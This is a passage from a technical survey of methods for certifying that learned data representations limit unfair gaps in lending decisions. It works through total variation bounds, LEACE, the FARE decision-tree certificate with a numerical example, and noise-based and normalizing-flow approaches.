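The total variation distance is ½ · (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. The optimal adversary guesses A at z₁ and B at z₃, and can guess either group at z₂. If it guesses A at z₂, it classifies 80% of group A and 40% of group B correctly, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.6. Again, 2 · 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

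A lender who accepts only z₁ approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 0.2, which equals the bound. A lender who accepts z₁ and z₃ approves 70% of each group, so the gap is 0. In general, if the lender approves applicants at z₁ with probability a₁ and those at z₃ with probability a₃, the gap is 0.2 · |a₁ − a₃|, and the decision at z₂ does not affect it. Of the eight possible sets of accepted values, four have a gap of 0.2 and the other four have a gap of 0.

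The bound is thus exact for the worst classifier but may be much larger than the gap of the classifier in use. The bureau computes it without knowing who repays, so it cannot tell which set of values a lender will choose to accept. A lender who now accepts z₁ and z₃ might retrain next year, find that applicants at z₃ have become bad risks, and stop accepting them. The gap would rise from 0 to 0.2, and the bureau's certificate would still be correct.

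Group sizes do not enter the calculation, but they would if the bureau used ordinary accuracy. Suppose 90% of all applicants belong to group A. Even at z₃, A then outnumbers B by 18 to 4, so the adversary with the highest ordinary accuracy predicts A for everyone. Its accuracy is no higher than it would be without z, yet a lender can still use z to produce a gap of 0.2. Madras and colleagues average the adversary's errors within each group partly for this reason. They warn that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, can misdirect the adversary when one group is much larger.

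### Conditions for the bound

The proof turns g into an adversary and relies on h* being at least as good. But h* is only the best adversary that sees z alone, so the argument fails for a lender who also uses a postcode. The proof also assumes that the lender's applicants follow the same P₀ and P₁ used to score the adversary, so the bound applies only to the population the bureau measured.

The bound covers every classifier only if the adversary receives z itself. In the proof by Madras and colleagues, the adversary h needs only the decisions of the classifier g, but an adversary limited to those decisions can measure only g's gap. They compared the two kinds of adversary on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute. They trained encoders, froze them, and then trained ordinary classifiers to predict claims for ten medical conditions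 not used to train the encoders. They measured each classifier's unfairness, without certifying a bound on it, as the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between the two age groups. The encoder trained against an adversary that received z gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks. On one of them, its unfairness was 0.199, compared with 0.450 for an encoder whose adversary had received only decisions and true labels.

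For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues apply the same argument to each true label separately. The difference in false positive rates is at most the distance between the groups' representations among people with y = 0, and the difference in true positive rates is at most that distance among people with y = 1. The bureau then needs labels, and the guarantee holds only for the task those labels describe.

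A bound on the parity gap does not limit the gap in approval rates among people who would repay. Suppose half of each group has representation z₁ and half has z₂. In group A, everyone at z₁ repays and nobody at z₂ does, while in group B the reverse is true. The distance between the two groups' distributions of representations is 0, so every classifier that uses only the representation satisfies demographic parity. Yet a lender who accepts only applicants at z₁ approves all the repayers in group A and none in group B.

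### McNamara, Ong and Williamson's other bounds

To apply the optimal adversary's rule, the bureau must decide for each z whether membership of group 1 is more likely than in the population as a whole. A small estimation error can reverse the decision where the two are nearly equal. McNamara and colleagues therefore give a second bound that avoids this threshold. It uses the conditional entropy H(s | z), the average uncertainty in bits about a person's group once z is known:

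Δ(g) ≤ 1 − H_b⁻¹(H(s | z)) / max(P(s = 0), P(s = 1))

H_b⁻¹(u) is the probability, between 0 and ½, of a yes-or-no event whose uncertainty is u bits. In the three-value example with groups of equal size, H(s | z) is about 0.957 bits and the bound is about 0.24, slightly above the exact value of 0.2. The bound can be much looser when the groups are unequal. If one group makes up 10% of the population and z is independent of s, the true gap of every classifier is 0, but the bound is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89.

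If a lender favours group 1, the approval rate of group 0 divided by that of group 1 is at least the smallest value of P₀(z)/P₁(z), so the bound depends on a single value of z. The lender may instead favour group 0, so the bureau also has to check P₁(z)/P₀(z). In the example, a lender who accepts only z₃ approves 20% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. Rare values matter much more for the ratio than for the gap. If some value occurs for one man in a thousand and for no woman, the total variation distance can be as low as 0.001, yet a lender who approves only people with that value approves no women, and the ratio is 0.

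The result on individual fairness covers one decision rule, not every classifier. McNamara and colleagues start from a rule that is individually fair on the original records x. Their encoder keeps the format of the data, so the lender can apply the same rule to the cleaned record f(x). If the encoder moves at most a share δ of people by more than a distance ε, then the chances of approval for a randomly drawn pair of people differ by at most d(x, x′) + 2ε, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The proof adds the distances from f(x) to x, from x to x′, and from x′ to f(x′). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 98% of pairs have chances that differ by at most their distance plus 0.1.

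The rule also stays useful if the encoder changes records only slightly, because the rule's average distance from the true repayment probabilities rises by at most the average distance between x and f(x). But in the experiments on the Adult income data and on criminal records from Florida, putting more weight on group fairness changed more records substantially, which weakens both results.

A lender who trains a new classifier on z gets no such guarantee. If two similar applicants have even slightly different representations, some classifier accepts one and refuses the other. A deterministic encoder can prevent this for every classifier only by giving both applicants the same z.

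### Guarantees for a limited class of classifiers

If the bureau knows which type of model lenders will train, it can try to protect against that type alone. The proof still works for a restricted class of classifiers, as long as reversing all of a classifier's decisions gives another classifier in the class. The accuracy of the best adversary in the class then bounds the parity gap of every classifier in the class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves such a bound for linear classifiers, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of the numbers in z exceeds a threshold. If the groups are equally large and no linear classifier guesses s with an accuracy more than ε above ½, every linear classifier has a parity gap of at most 2ε.

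LEACE gives a different guarantee, which is easy to mistake for this one. It equalises the groups' average embeddings, so that no linear predictor of s has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that these two conditions are equivalent to each other and to two more: every coordinate of z has zero covariance with s, and every linear score has the same average in both groups.

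LEACE meets these conditions for two groups by rescaling the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance, removing the one direction that correlates with s, and undoing the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues call the last condition statistical parity, but it concerns the average score, whereas a lender approves people whose scores exceed a threshold.

Classifiers can still have large gaps when these conditions hold, as an example adapted from Ravfogel and colleagues shows. Suppose z consists of two numbers. Half the men are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the women are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups have the average (0, 0), so all the conditions hold and LEACE would change nothing. A linear classifier that approves applicants when the two numbers add up to more than 1 approves half the men and no women, a gap of 0.5. A nonlinear classifier that approves applicants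 when the product of the two numbers is positive approves every man and no woman, a gap of 1.

A lender can get the same result with linear scores alone. It computes one score for each of the four corners, assigns each applicant to the corner with the highest score, and approves applicants in the two corners where the men are. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this attack on short biographies, after using a related method to remove gender from the embeddings. When they trained the sorting step specifically to reveal gender, four to eight categories were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. Ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less of it between pairs of professions, so the attack matters mainly when a lender intends to discriminate.

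Even a lender that is merely indifferent to fairness can undo part of the benefit by retraining. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the same kind of data, the difference between men's and women's true positive rates across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the altered embeddings raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but it also raised the difference to 0.158. LEACE doesn't guarantee anything about true positive rates, and He and colleagues prove that it can't simply add such a guarantee. If the task and the attribute are associated, a representation can have equal group averages both overall and among people with the same true label only if it loses all linear information about the task. In the mortgage example, a third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones repay. A score that averages 0.7 for repayers and 0.2 for everyone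 else in both groups therefore averages 0.37 for experienced workers and 0.25 for young ones.

Kernel models, a wider class, score an applicant by a weighted sum of similarities to known examples, which lets them draw curved boundaries. *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2020) extends to these models the idea of subtracting each group's average from its members' values. Every kernel prediction from the new features is uncorrelated with the sensitive attribute. The paper states that this does not guarantee full independence, so a threshold on the score can again produce a gap between groups.

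Tan, Fredrikson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models*, find the functions that capture the information about s in the data and keep only functions uncorrelated with them. They assume that the new features and s are jointly normal, so that zero correlation implies independence. They defend this assumption as reasonable for data with many dimensions, but it fails in the standard case, where s has two values, as with sex, because such an attribute is never normally distributed.

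The argument for designing a representation around one type of model is that protecting against all models can reduce accuracy and fairness. Designing for one type is reasonable when one company builds both the encoder and the classifier, but not for a credit bureau that cannot choose its lenders' models.

Even among kernel models, the result depends on which similarity measure the bureau tests. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022) warns that an encoder trained against a single kernel can hide information at a scale very different from that kernel's, so it uses a range of scales. Another earlier method covers only adversaries whose output changes gradually with z, but Balunović and colleagues object that the optimal adversary usually jumps from one guess to the other.

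### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

To avoid all these restrictions, the bureau would have to compute the total variation distance directly, which requires P₀(z) and P₁(z) at every z. An ordinary neural encoder does not provide these densities, because many records x can map to the same z and the density at z combines contributions from all of them. Balunović and colleagues point out that this makes the calculation intractable for standard networks even when the distribution of the original records is known.

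Counting records does not give the true distance either. If the encoder outputs 50 decimal numbers, all 20,000 test records will probably have different representations. Each observed z then belongs to one person, and so to one group, and the formula applied to the observed frequencies gives a distance of 1, even if the representation contains no information about sex.

A trained adversary can underestimate the worst possible gap, because a better adversary may exist. If a network has a balanced accuracy of 0.53 on the population, we know only that the worst possible gap is at least 0.06. McNamara and colleagues used a network of 100 hidden units to estimate h* in their experiments, so the bounds they report are estimates and could be too low.

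Training against such an adversary can fail even on a simple problem. Balunović and colleagues built one that describes each person with two numbers. Flipping the signs of one group's numbers makes the groups identical and keeps everything needed to predict the label. They ran adversarial training 100 times with different random starts, and it rarely found a representation that hid which group a person belonged to.

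Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can protect against every nonlinear adversary and keep the rest of the data intact. In the worst case, the data could contain s in encrypted form, so that no adversary with realistic computing power would do better than chance, but the optimal adversary, which has unlimited computing power, would recover s completely. Jovanović and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the encoder to a finite list of outputs, which makes the distance a short sum like the one in the three-value example.

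## Certifying representations that take finitely many values

If an encoder has only a few possible outputs, the bureau can count how many men and how many women in a sample receive each one. From those counts it can estimate the largest parity gap any lender could produce, then add a margin for sampling error. Jovanović and colleagues built a complete method on this idea, called FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders). A restricted encoder maps every record x to one of k fixed values z₁, …, z_k, and the people who share a value form a cell.

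### Requirements for a practical certificate

Jovanović and colleagues set five requirements:

- The certificate holds with high probability for the particular records the bureau collected.
- It holds at the actual sample size.
- It assumes nothing about how the data are distributed.
- It assumes nothing about the type of classifier a lender trains.
- The bureau can compute it on real data and gets a value below 1.

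Jovanović and colleagues say that no earlier method for fair representations meets all five, though they grant that the weaker assurances these methods give may be enough for other uses. The adversarial and kernel methods described earlier each fail at least one, and most of the papers contain no valid bound computed on a real dataset.

The third requirement still assumes that the records are independent draws from the population the lenders will serve. A sample that includes many couples who applied together gives a bureau less information than the same number of independent records would. The fifth requirement is also weak. A certificate of 0.73 meets it, yet would allow a lender to approve 80% of one group and 7% of the other.

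### A decision tree as the encoder

FARE's encoder is a decision tree. Training starts with all the records in one node. The algorithm picks a feature and a threshold, such as an income of 40,000, divides the records in two, and repeats this on the resulting nodes. The final nodes, or leaves, are the k cells. Everyone in a leaf gets the same representation, which consists of the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature among the leaf's training records. A lender therefore receives one of only k possible records, each of which looks like an ordinary applicant's record.

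An ordinary classification tree chooses splits that separate repayers from non-repayers. A common measure of how mixed a node is, the Gini impurity, is Gini_y = 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of repayers. It is 0 if everyone has the same label and 0.5 if the labels are evenly split. FARE adds a term for the sensitive attribute and minimises

FairGini = (1 − γ) · Gini_y + γ · (0.5 − Gini_s)

averaged over the two new nodes in proportion to their size. Gini_s is the same measure applied to group membership, so the second term penalises nodes in which one group dominates.

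Suppose a node holds equal numbers of men and women, half of whom repay. Splitting on income gives two equal nodes, one with 80% repayers and 80% men, the other with 20% repayers and 20% men. Splitting on payment history gives nodes with 70% and 30% repayers, and both are half men. The algorithm chooses the split with the lower score. With γ = 0.2, the score is 0.292 for income and 0.336 for payment history, so it splits on income. With γ = 0.5, the score is 0.25 for income and 0.21 for payment history, so it splits on payment history.

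The penalty also works when one group is much larger, because splitting a node can never raise the average Gini_s. The best possible split therefore leaves both new nodes with the same mix of groups as the old one.

Because a tree that separates one category at a time uses up many cells, FARE divides the categories of a categorical feature into two sets. With 20 occupations there are more than half a million ways to do this, so FARE sorts the occupations and considers only cuts in the sorted list. Sorting by repayment rate provably finds the best split when γ = 0. For larger γ, FARE also tries orderings that take each category's mix of groups into account, but it is not guaranteed to find the best split.

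### From counts to a certificate

As shown earlier, no classifier's gap can exceed 2 · BA(h*) − 1, where h* is the optimal adversary. Bayes' rule lets the bureau write the balanced accuracy of h* in terms of the mix of groups in each cell:

BA(h*) = Σ P(z_i) · max( P(s = 0 | z_i) / (2 · P(s = 0)), P(s = 1 | z_i) / (2 · P(s = 1)) )

The bureau doesn't know any of the probabilities on the right, so FARE bounds them in three steps, each with its own error probability.

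**Group sizes.** Jovanović and colleagues call the groups' shares of the population base rates, although these shares concern group membership and not repayment. If m of the n training records belong to group 0, a Clopper–Pearson interval gives

B(ε_b/2; m, n − m + 1) < P(s = 0) < B(1 − ε_b/2; m + 1, n − m)

where B(p; v, w) is the p-th quantile of a beta distribution with parameters v and w. The chance that this interval misses the true share is at most ε_b at any sample size. The two ends of the interval give upper limits, ᾱ₀ and ᾱ₁, on the factors 1/(2 · P(s = 0)) and 1/(2 · P(s = 1)). Training records are safe to use here because the sizes of the groups do not depend on the tree.

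**Shares within each cell.** This step needs separate validation records because the algorithm chose its splits partly for how well they mixed the groups in the training data. For each of the k cells, the bureau computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the group shares with error probability ε_c/k. It multiplies the upper limit on group 0's share by ᾱ₀ and the upper limit on group 1's share by ᾱ₁. The larger product, t_i, is an upper limit on the cell's contribution to the sum before weighting.

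**The weighted sum.** The bureau still doesn't know how much of the population falls in each cell. It therefore gives every record in a third set, the test data, the t_i of its cell and takes the average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to fall below its expected value, which leads to

S* = average t_i + (b − a) · √( ln(1/ε_s) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of test records, and a and b are the smallest and largest t_i. The test records must be new, because the inequality treats the t_i as constants.

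The certificate is T* = 2S* − 1. By the union bound, the chance that at least one step fails is at most ε_b + ε_c + ε_s, whether or not the failures are independent.

### The three-value example with real samples

In the earlier example, group A received z₁, z₂ and z₃ with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and group B with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The true distance was 0.2. Suppose the bureau has 10,000 people in each of the three sets of data, half from each group, and the counts match the probabilities exactly. It wants 95% confidence and sets ε_b = 0.01, ε_c = 0.03 and ε_s = 0.01.

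The interval for group A's share of the population runs from about 0.487 to 0.513, so ᾱ₀ and ᾱ₁ are both 1/(2 · 0.487), or about 1.027. The cells then give these values:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from A and B | 2,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Share of the larger group | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Upper limit on that share | 0.645 | 0.524 | 0.689 |
| t_i | 0.662 | 0.538 | 0.707 |

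The cells hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the test records, so the average t_i is 0.638. Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.003, which gives S* ≈ 0.6407 and a certificate of 0.281. These figures use the exact beta quantiles, but a normal approximation gives the same result to three decimals. With the error shares that Jovanović and colleagues used (0.005, 0.04 and 0.005), the certificate would be 0.283.

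The certificate exceeds the true distance by 0.081. The intervals within the cells account for 0.043 of this gap, the uncertainty about group sizes for 0.033, and Hoeffding's inequality for 0.005. The gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The certificate would be about 0.47 with 1,000 people in each set and about 0.225 with 100,000.

The 95% guarantee applies to a tree chosen before anyone looks at the validation and test records. If the bureau certifies 50 trees on the same records and publishes the lowest result, it is more likely to publish a certificate that is too low. This is the multiple comparisons problem, and it is why Luo and colleagues test only one encoder per run. Dividing each error share by 50 restores the guarantee for whichever tree the bureau picks. In the example, this raises the certificate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

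### How much of the margin is avoidable

The number of cells matters more. Suppose the bureau uses 100 cells, and each holds 50 men and 50 women from the validation data. The sample shows no difference between the groups, yet the certificate is about 0.40. The intervals are wide because each is now based on 100 people and has an error probability of only 0.0003. FARE also adds up the worst cases from all the cells, although the errors in different cells would partly cancel.

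A different calculation avoids much of this. The total variation distance computed from sample frequencies is, on average, at least as large as the true distance, because the distance is a convex function of the frequencies. Replacing one person's record changes it by at most 1 divided by the size of that person's group in the sample. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of many independent records, then gives with confidence 1 − ε

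true distance ≤ sample distance + √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(1/ε) / 2 )

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people from each group. With 5,000 from each and ε = 0.05, the added margin is about 0.024. The certificate in the three-value example falls from 0.28 to about 0.22, and the bureau needs only one set of held-out records.

This bound also gets looser when there are too many cells, but less so than FARE's. Even if 100 equally common cells reveal nothing about sex, chance imbalances in the sample will produce a distance of about 0.08 and a certificate of about 0.10. FARE's certificates are therefore loose partly because of how FARE combines its intervals, and a bureau could tighten them without collecting more data or changing the tree.

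### Results on income and health data

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the sensitive attribute is sex. One version of the data covers California and has about 166,000 training records. The other covers the whole country and has 1.4 million. They also used Health, a set of insurance records. Its task is to predict a score for a patient's other illnesses, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient is above or below 60.

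FARE's trade-off between accuracy and the measured gap was similar to or better than that of earlier methods, none of which came with a practical certificate. Classifiers trained on its most accurate representations were at most about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a classifier trained on the original data. Doubling the national dataset did not change this difference. FARE took about 3 seconds on the California data, while four other methods took 19 to 57 minutes with a graphics processor.

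A small tree is also easy to read. One tree for the national data had six cells, a measured gap of 0.005 and an accuracy of 75.1%. One cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and an occupation in management, business or science.

On Health, they examined one representation more closely. A small neural network trained on it had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2%, and the certificate was 39.1%. They then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, including other neural networks, random forests, decision trees and logistic regression. Half were trained for accuracy and half for the largest possible gap. All 24 had gaps below 39.1%, but some of the models trained only for accuracy had a larger gap than the original network. A bureau that tested only the original network and reported 26.2% would have understated the unfairness of models that lenders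 might train in good faith.

The 24 classifiers illustrate the certificate but are a weak test of it. With a restricted encoder, the bureau can compute the largest gap in its sample from the counts, without training any classifiers.

In another experiment, Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of cells under three groups of settings. The table shows the settings that put the least weight (γ = 0.3) and the most weight (γ = 0.999) on fairness.

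| Maximum cells | γ = 0.3: accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate | γ = 0.999: accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 | 77.4% | 0.008 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |

With γ = 0.3, going from 3 to 50 cells lowered the measured gap of the trained classifier but more than doubled the certificate. Part of the increase is real, because dividing a cell can only give a hostile lender more ways to separate the groups. The rest comes from having fewer people per cell. The table doesn't show how much each effect contributes. The γ = 0.999 runs also used different settings from the γ = 0.3 runs, setting aside half the training data for validation instead of a tenth and requiring at least 1,000 people per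 leaf instead of 10.

Certificates were tighter on the national data than on the California data, as expected, because the national data has more records. To isolate the effect of sample size, Jovanović and colleagues copied the California records up to 32 times and found that the certified bounds fell considerably. They point out that this only simulates a larger sample. If a bureau copied its own records, it would get a lower number, but that number would no longer be a valid bound for its population.

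FARE's results were somewhat worse when it was trained on California data from 2015 and evaluated on data from 2016. In a case like this, the bureau can keep the old tree and compute a new certificate from a fresh sample, since the proof only requires the tree to be fixed beforehand.

The procedure extends to other fairness measures and more groups. For equal opportunity, the bureau applies it only to people who repaid. For equalized odds, the bureau applies the procedure once to people who repaid and once to everyone else, with half the error probability each time. With three racial groups, it certifies each of the three pairs, with a third of the error probability for each. The procedure needs no change for decisions with more than two outcomes, because a lender can always produce the largest gap using just two of them. On Health, the certificates for equalized odds became much looser as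 accuracy rose.

### What merging people into cells costs

The bureau may not know which tasks its lenders will have, so Jovanović and colleagues also tested whether FARE's representations are useful for new tasks. On Health, they predicted five groups of medical conditions that were not used in training. For each task, they looked for the most accurate classifier with a measured gap of at most 0.20 and the most accurate one with a measured gap of at most 0.05.

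At the looser limit, the best of three competing methods beat FARE on every task, by between 0.5 and 5.6 percentage points. At the stricter limit, FARE equalled or beat all three, and on one task it was the only method to reach the limit. The certificates ranged from 0.12 to 0.73. At the looser limit all were at least 0.48, so a lender trying to discriminate might have used the same representation to produce a gap several times larger. Luo and colleagues also found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap they wanted to guarantee.

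Limiting a representation to finitely many values need not reduce accuracy much on a single known task, according to *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024). They look for the most accurate representation, from any type of encoder, whose total variation distance stays within a set limit. They prove that people from the same group with the same probability of repaying can share representations without any loss of accuracy or fairness. The bureau can therefore replace each record with the person's group and repayment probability, and round that probability to a limited number of levels. In the best representations, each value of z comes from at most one level in each group. With ten levels per group, there are 100 pairs of levels, and a few values of z for each pair are enough to come close to the optimum.

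This suggests that some of FARE's loss comes from using a tree with few cells rather than from the finite list itself. But the optimum may be hard to reach with a certificate. It can require an encoder that takes each person's group as input and chooses z partly at random, and a few hundred values would make FARE's bounds very loose on 10,000 records. The result also applies to only one task at a time. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying a mortgage may have very different chances of making an insurance claim, and an encoder that merges them hides that difference from an insurer.

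### Other encoders with finitely many values

FARE's certification procedure works with any restricted encoder. Jovanović and colleagues tried it on k-means clustering, which groups similar records without regard to the sensitive attribute, using 2 to 500 clusters. The certificates were valid, but the certificates and the measured gaps were both much worse than those of the fair trees. Limiting the number of outputs makes unfairness easier to measure but does not reduce it.

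They exclude the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues from their definition because that encoder assigns people to prototypes at random. The exclusion seems unnecessary for the certificate, because the three steps require only independent pairs of z and s, with z from a finite list. Random assignment provides such pairs if the bureau draws one prototype per person and releases only its number. A lender who could request several draws for the same applicant would learn more than the certificate accounts for.

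Many other methods produce a finite number of values, but too many to count. *Fair Representations by Compression* (2021) encodes each person as a string of bits and penalises long codes. As in the variational fair autoencoder, the decoder receives s separately, so the code does not have to contain it. A 30-bit code has more than a billion possible values, so almost every person in a sample of 20,000 could have a different one.

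In *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid counting whole codes. Each neuron in one layer of their network outputs 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that depends on the person's record. They compute how much information each neuron alone carries about s, add up the results, and state that the total is an upper bound on the information the whole layer carries about s.

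That statement is false in general. If men receive the codes 00 and 11 equally often and women receive 01 and 10 equally often, the total is 0, but the two bits together reveal everyone's sex, as in the four-corner example for LEACE. The proof assumes that knowing s cannot make the neurons more strongly correlated, but in this example it makes two independent bits perfectly correlated. The total can therefore serve as a training target but not as a certificate. The method may still work well in practice, since the automated attackers in later experiments by Cerrato and colleagues recovered little about s from its representations at high γ. If the layer has only five bits, the bureau can treat its 32 codes as cells and certify them by counting.

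Newer methods often use a codebook, a list of K learned vectors, and replace the encoder's output with the nearest vector in it. The discrete version in *Privacy for Fairness* (2024) represents each person by a single position in the codebook, so there are only K possible values. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) represents each row of a table by several such positions. Four positions and a codebook of 256 vectors would allow over 4 billion combinations, far too many for a certificate based on counts.

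Work on clustering also uses this measure of unfairness. *Fair Bayesian Model-Based Clustering* (2025) measures the gap between groups by the total variation distance over clusters, and controls it by matching people across groups. If a bureau pairs 5,000 women one-to-one with 5,000 men and splits only 250 of the pairs between clusters, the distance in the sample is at most 250/5,000, or 0.05. A certificate for the population would still need a margin for sampling error.

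The simplest restricted encoder sorts a single attribute into bins. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2025) chooses the bins so that each has the same mix of groups as the whole dataset. The algorithm sorts people by an attribute such as income and tracks the share of, for example, women among everyone up to each point. A bin boundary can go only where this running share equals the overall share. In the paper's example with 16 people, eight from each group, four bins of four people would put three members of one group and one of the other in the lowest bin. With bins of six, two, four and four people, each bin has equal numbers from both groups.

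Exact balance is sometimes impossible, so they also provide algorithms that allow a deviation of up to ε in each bin. They state that balanced bins alone do not guarantee fair decisions later. One reason is that a lender usually sees several attributes at once, and two balanced attributes can together reveal a person's group, as the two bits do. To certify the whole record, the bureau would have to treat every combination of bins as a cell, and six attributes with four bins each give 4,096 cells.

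## Certifying continuous representations with noise, densities or a trained adversary

Most neural encoders output lists of decimal numbers, so the bureau cannot count people per cell. To find out how well the best adversary could tell men from women, the bureau can instead add noise to the representations, use an encoder whose output probabilities it can calculate, or train an adversary and measure its success on new people.

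### Why a sample is not enough without noise

In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala asked which encoders a bureau can certify from a finite sample. Their answer depends on the chi-squared mutual information between a record x and its representation z:

I_χ²(x; z) = average of ( P(z | x) / P(z) − 1 )²

The average runs over people x and, separately, over representations z drawn from the whole population. It is 0 if the encoder ignores the record and large if people have representations that hardly anyone else shares. For a deterministic encoder with K possible outputs, it is K − 1.

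Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that for any such encoder and any method of training an adversary on n records, there is a population in which the adversary's gap is, on average, at least (1 − 1/I_χ²)ⁿ below the true worst gap. The proof uses K equally common outputs. For each output, a coin flip decides whether everyone who has it is a man or a woman. The output therefore determines a person's sex, and the worst gap is 1. But the adversary can do no better than chance on outputs missing from its training records. With 20,000 records and a million outputs, 98% of new applicants have such an output, and the adversary's gap averages only about 0.02. With 1,000 outputs, practically all of them would appear in the training records. A one-to-one encoder on continuous data has no limit on K, so no sample is large enough for every population.

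A particular population may be much easier for an adversary. Gitiaux and Rangwala describe an encoder with infinitely many outputs, the i-th of which has probability 1/(i(i + 1)), and again each output belongs to one sex. The chi-squared information is infinite, although the ordinary mutual information is finite. The most common output covers half the population, and after 100 records an adversary would know the sex of about 91% of new people. Gitiaux and Rangwala's statement that no adversary would detect anything is therefore too pessimistic. Infinite chi-squared information rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible population.

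### Adding noise

Their remedy is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in z. Applicants with similar representations can then produce the same output, so each record tells the adversary something about other people too. If every representation lies within a distance R of the origin before the noise, I_χ² is at most exp(R²/σ²) within each group. The average shortfall of a suitable adversary is then at most

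2 · exp(R²/(2σ²)) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people from each group. The number of dimensions does not matter, but the amount of noise matters enormously. With 10,000 people from each group, the bound is 0.07 for σ = R and 0.30 for σ = R/2. For σ = R/3 it is 3.6, which is useless because a gap cannot exceed 1. In one experiment on the Adult income data, Gitiaux and Rangwala used σ = 0.015. At that noise level and with 10,000 people per group, the bound is below 1 only if every representation lies within about 0.04 of the origin.

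The adversary in this theorem needs no training. It places a bell curve on the representation of each known person, adds up the curves within each group, and guesses the group whose total is higher at z. Gitiaux and Rangwala use its measured gap as the certificate. This certificate is weaker than those for cells, because the theorem limits only the average shortfall over many samples. Even with an average of 0.07, the shortfall could be 1 in 5% of samples. The measured gap also tends to be too low, because the best adversary's gap is at least as large as this one's.

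Their experiments show both the benefit of noise and this tendency. They used Swiss Roll, an artificial dataset in which each group forms a rolled-up sheet of points, and DSprites, a set of images of simple shapes. After training each encoder, they trained a new network to predict the group. The figures are medians of 100 simulations.

| Data | Method | Gap estimated by the producer | Gap of the new network |
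|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Roll | Adversarial training | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Swiss Roll | Noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| DSprites | Adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| DSprites | Noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Noise removed most but not all of the underestimation. On Swiss Roll, it also raised the error in reconstructing the original points from 0.09 to 1.19.

A bureau can get a proper certificate from a noisy encoder with the McDiarmid calculation described earlier for cells. It fixes the encoder, takes new records, and computes the total variation distance between the two groups' averaged bell curves. The margin is the same as for cells, about 0.024 with 5,000 people from each group and 95% confidence, whatever the noise level or the number of dimensions. The bureau has to estimate the distance by random draws, but a million draws add less than 0.002 to the margin and 1 percentage point to the probability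 of error.

This certificate is still useless if there is too little noise, because the bell curves then hardly overlap and the computed distance is close to 1 even when the representation is harmless. As with randomly assigned prototypes, the bureau must also release only one draw per applicant.

### Invertible encoders and exact densities

Balunović and colleagues chose an encoder for which they could calculate the optimal adversary directly. Fair normalizing flows use two encoders, f₀ for group 0 and f₁ for group 1, and each is an invertible neural network of a type called a normalizing flow. Only one record in each group can lead to a given z, so the density of z follows from the density of that record, corrected for how much the encoder stretches or compresses the data at that point:

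p_Zs(z) = p_s(f_s⁻¹(z)) · | det ∂f_s⁻¹(z)/∂z |

Suppose men's incomes are spread evenly between 20,000 and 60,000, and women's between 20,000 and 40,000. The bureau divides a man's income by 40,000. It divides a woman's income by 20,000 and subtracts 0.5. Both groups are now spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 with a density of 1. A man who earns 40,000 and a woman who earns 30,000 both get z = 1, and no adversary can tell from z which of them is the man.

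When the bureau knows both densities, it can use the optimal adversary, which guesses the group with the higher density at z. The bureau draws records from each group, encodes them, and counts this adversary's guesses. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 21,850 draws from each group are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true distance is at most 0.02 above the estimate. These counts provide no useful gradient, so during training the method instead minimises the KL divergence between the groups in both directions, which gives an upper bound on the distance.

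For categorical data, the best invertible encoders need no training. Suppose 50% of the men are clerks, 30% nurses and 20% drivers, while 20% of the women are clerks, 30% nurses and 50% drivers. The bureau gives the most common occupation in each group the same code, then the next most common, and so on. The distance between the two groups' codes is 0, but male clerks share a code with female drivers. If most clerks repay and most drivers do not, the lender loses the information it needs. Balunović and colleagues therefore also offer a version that matches people only within the same predicted label, and they randomly mix the two versions to reach a compromise.

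### The density of the original records

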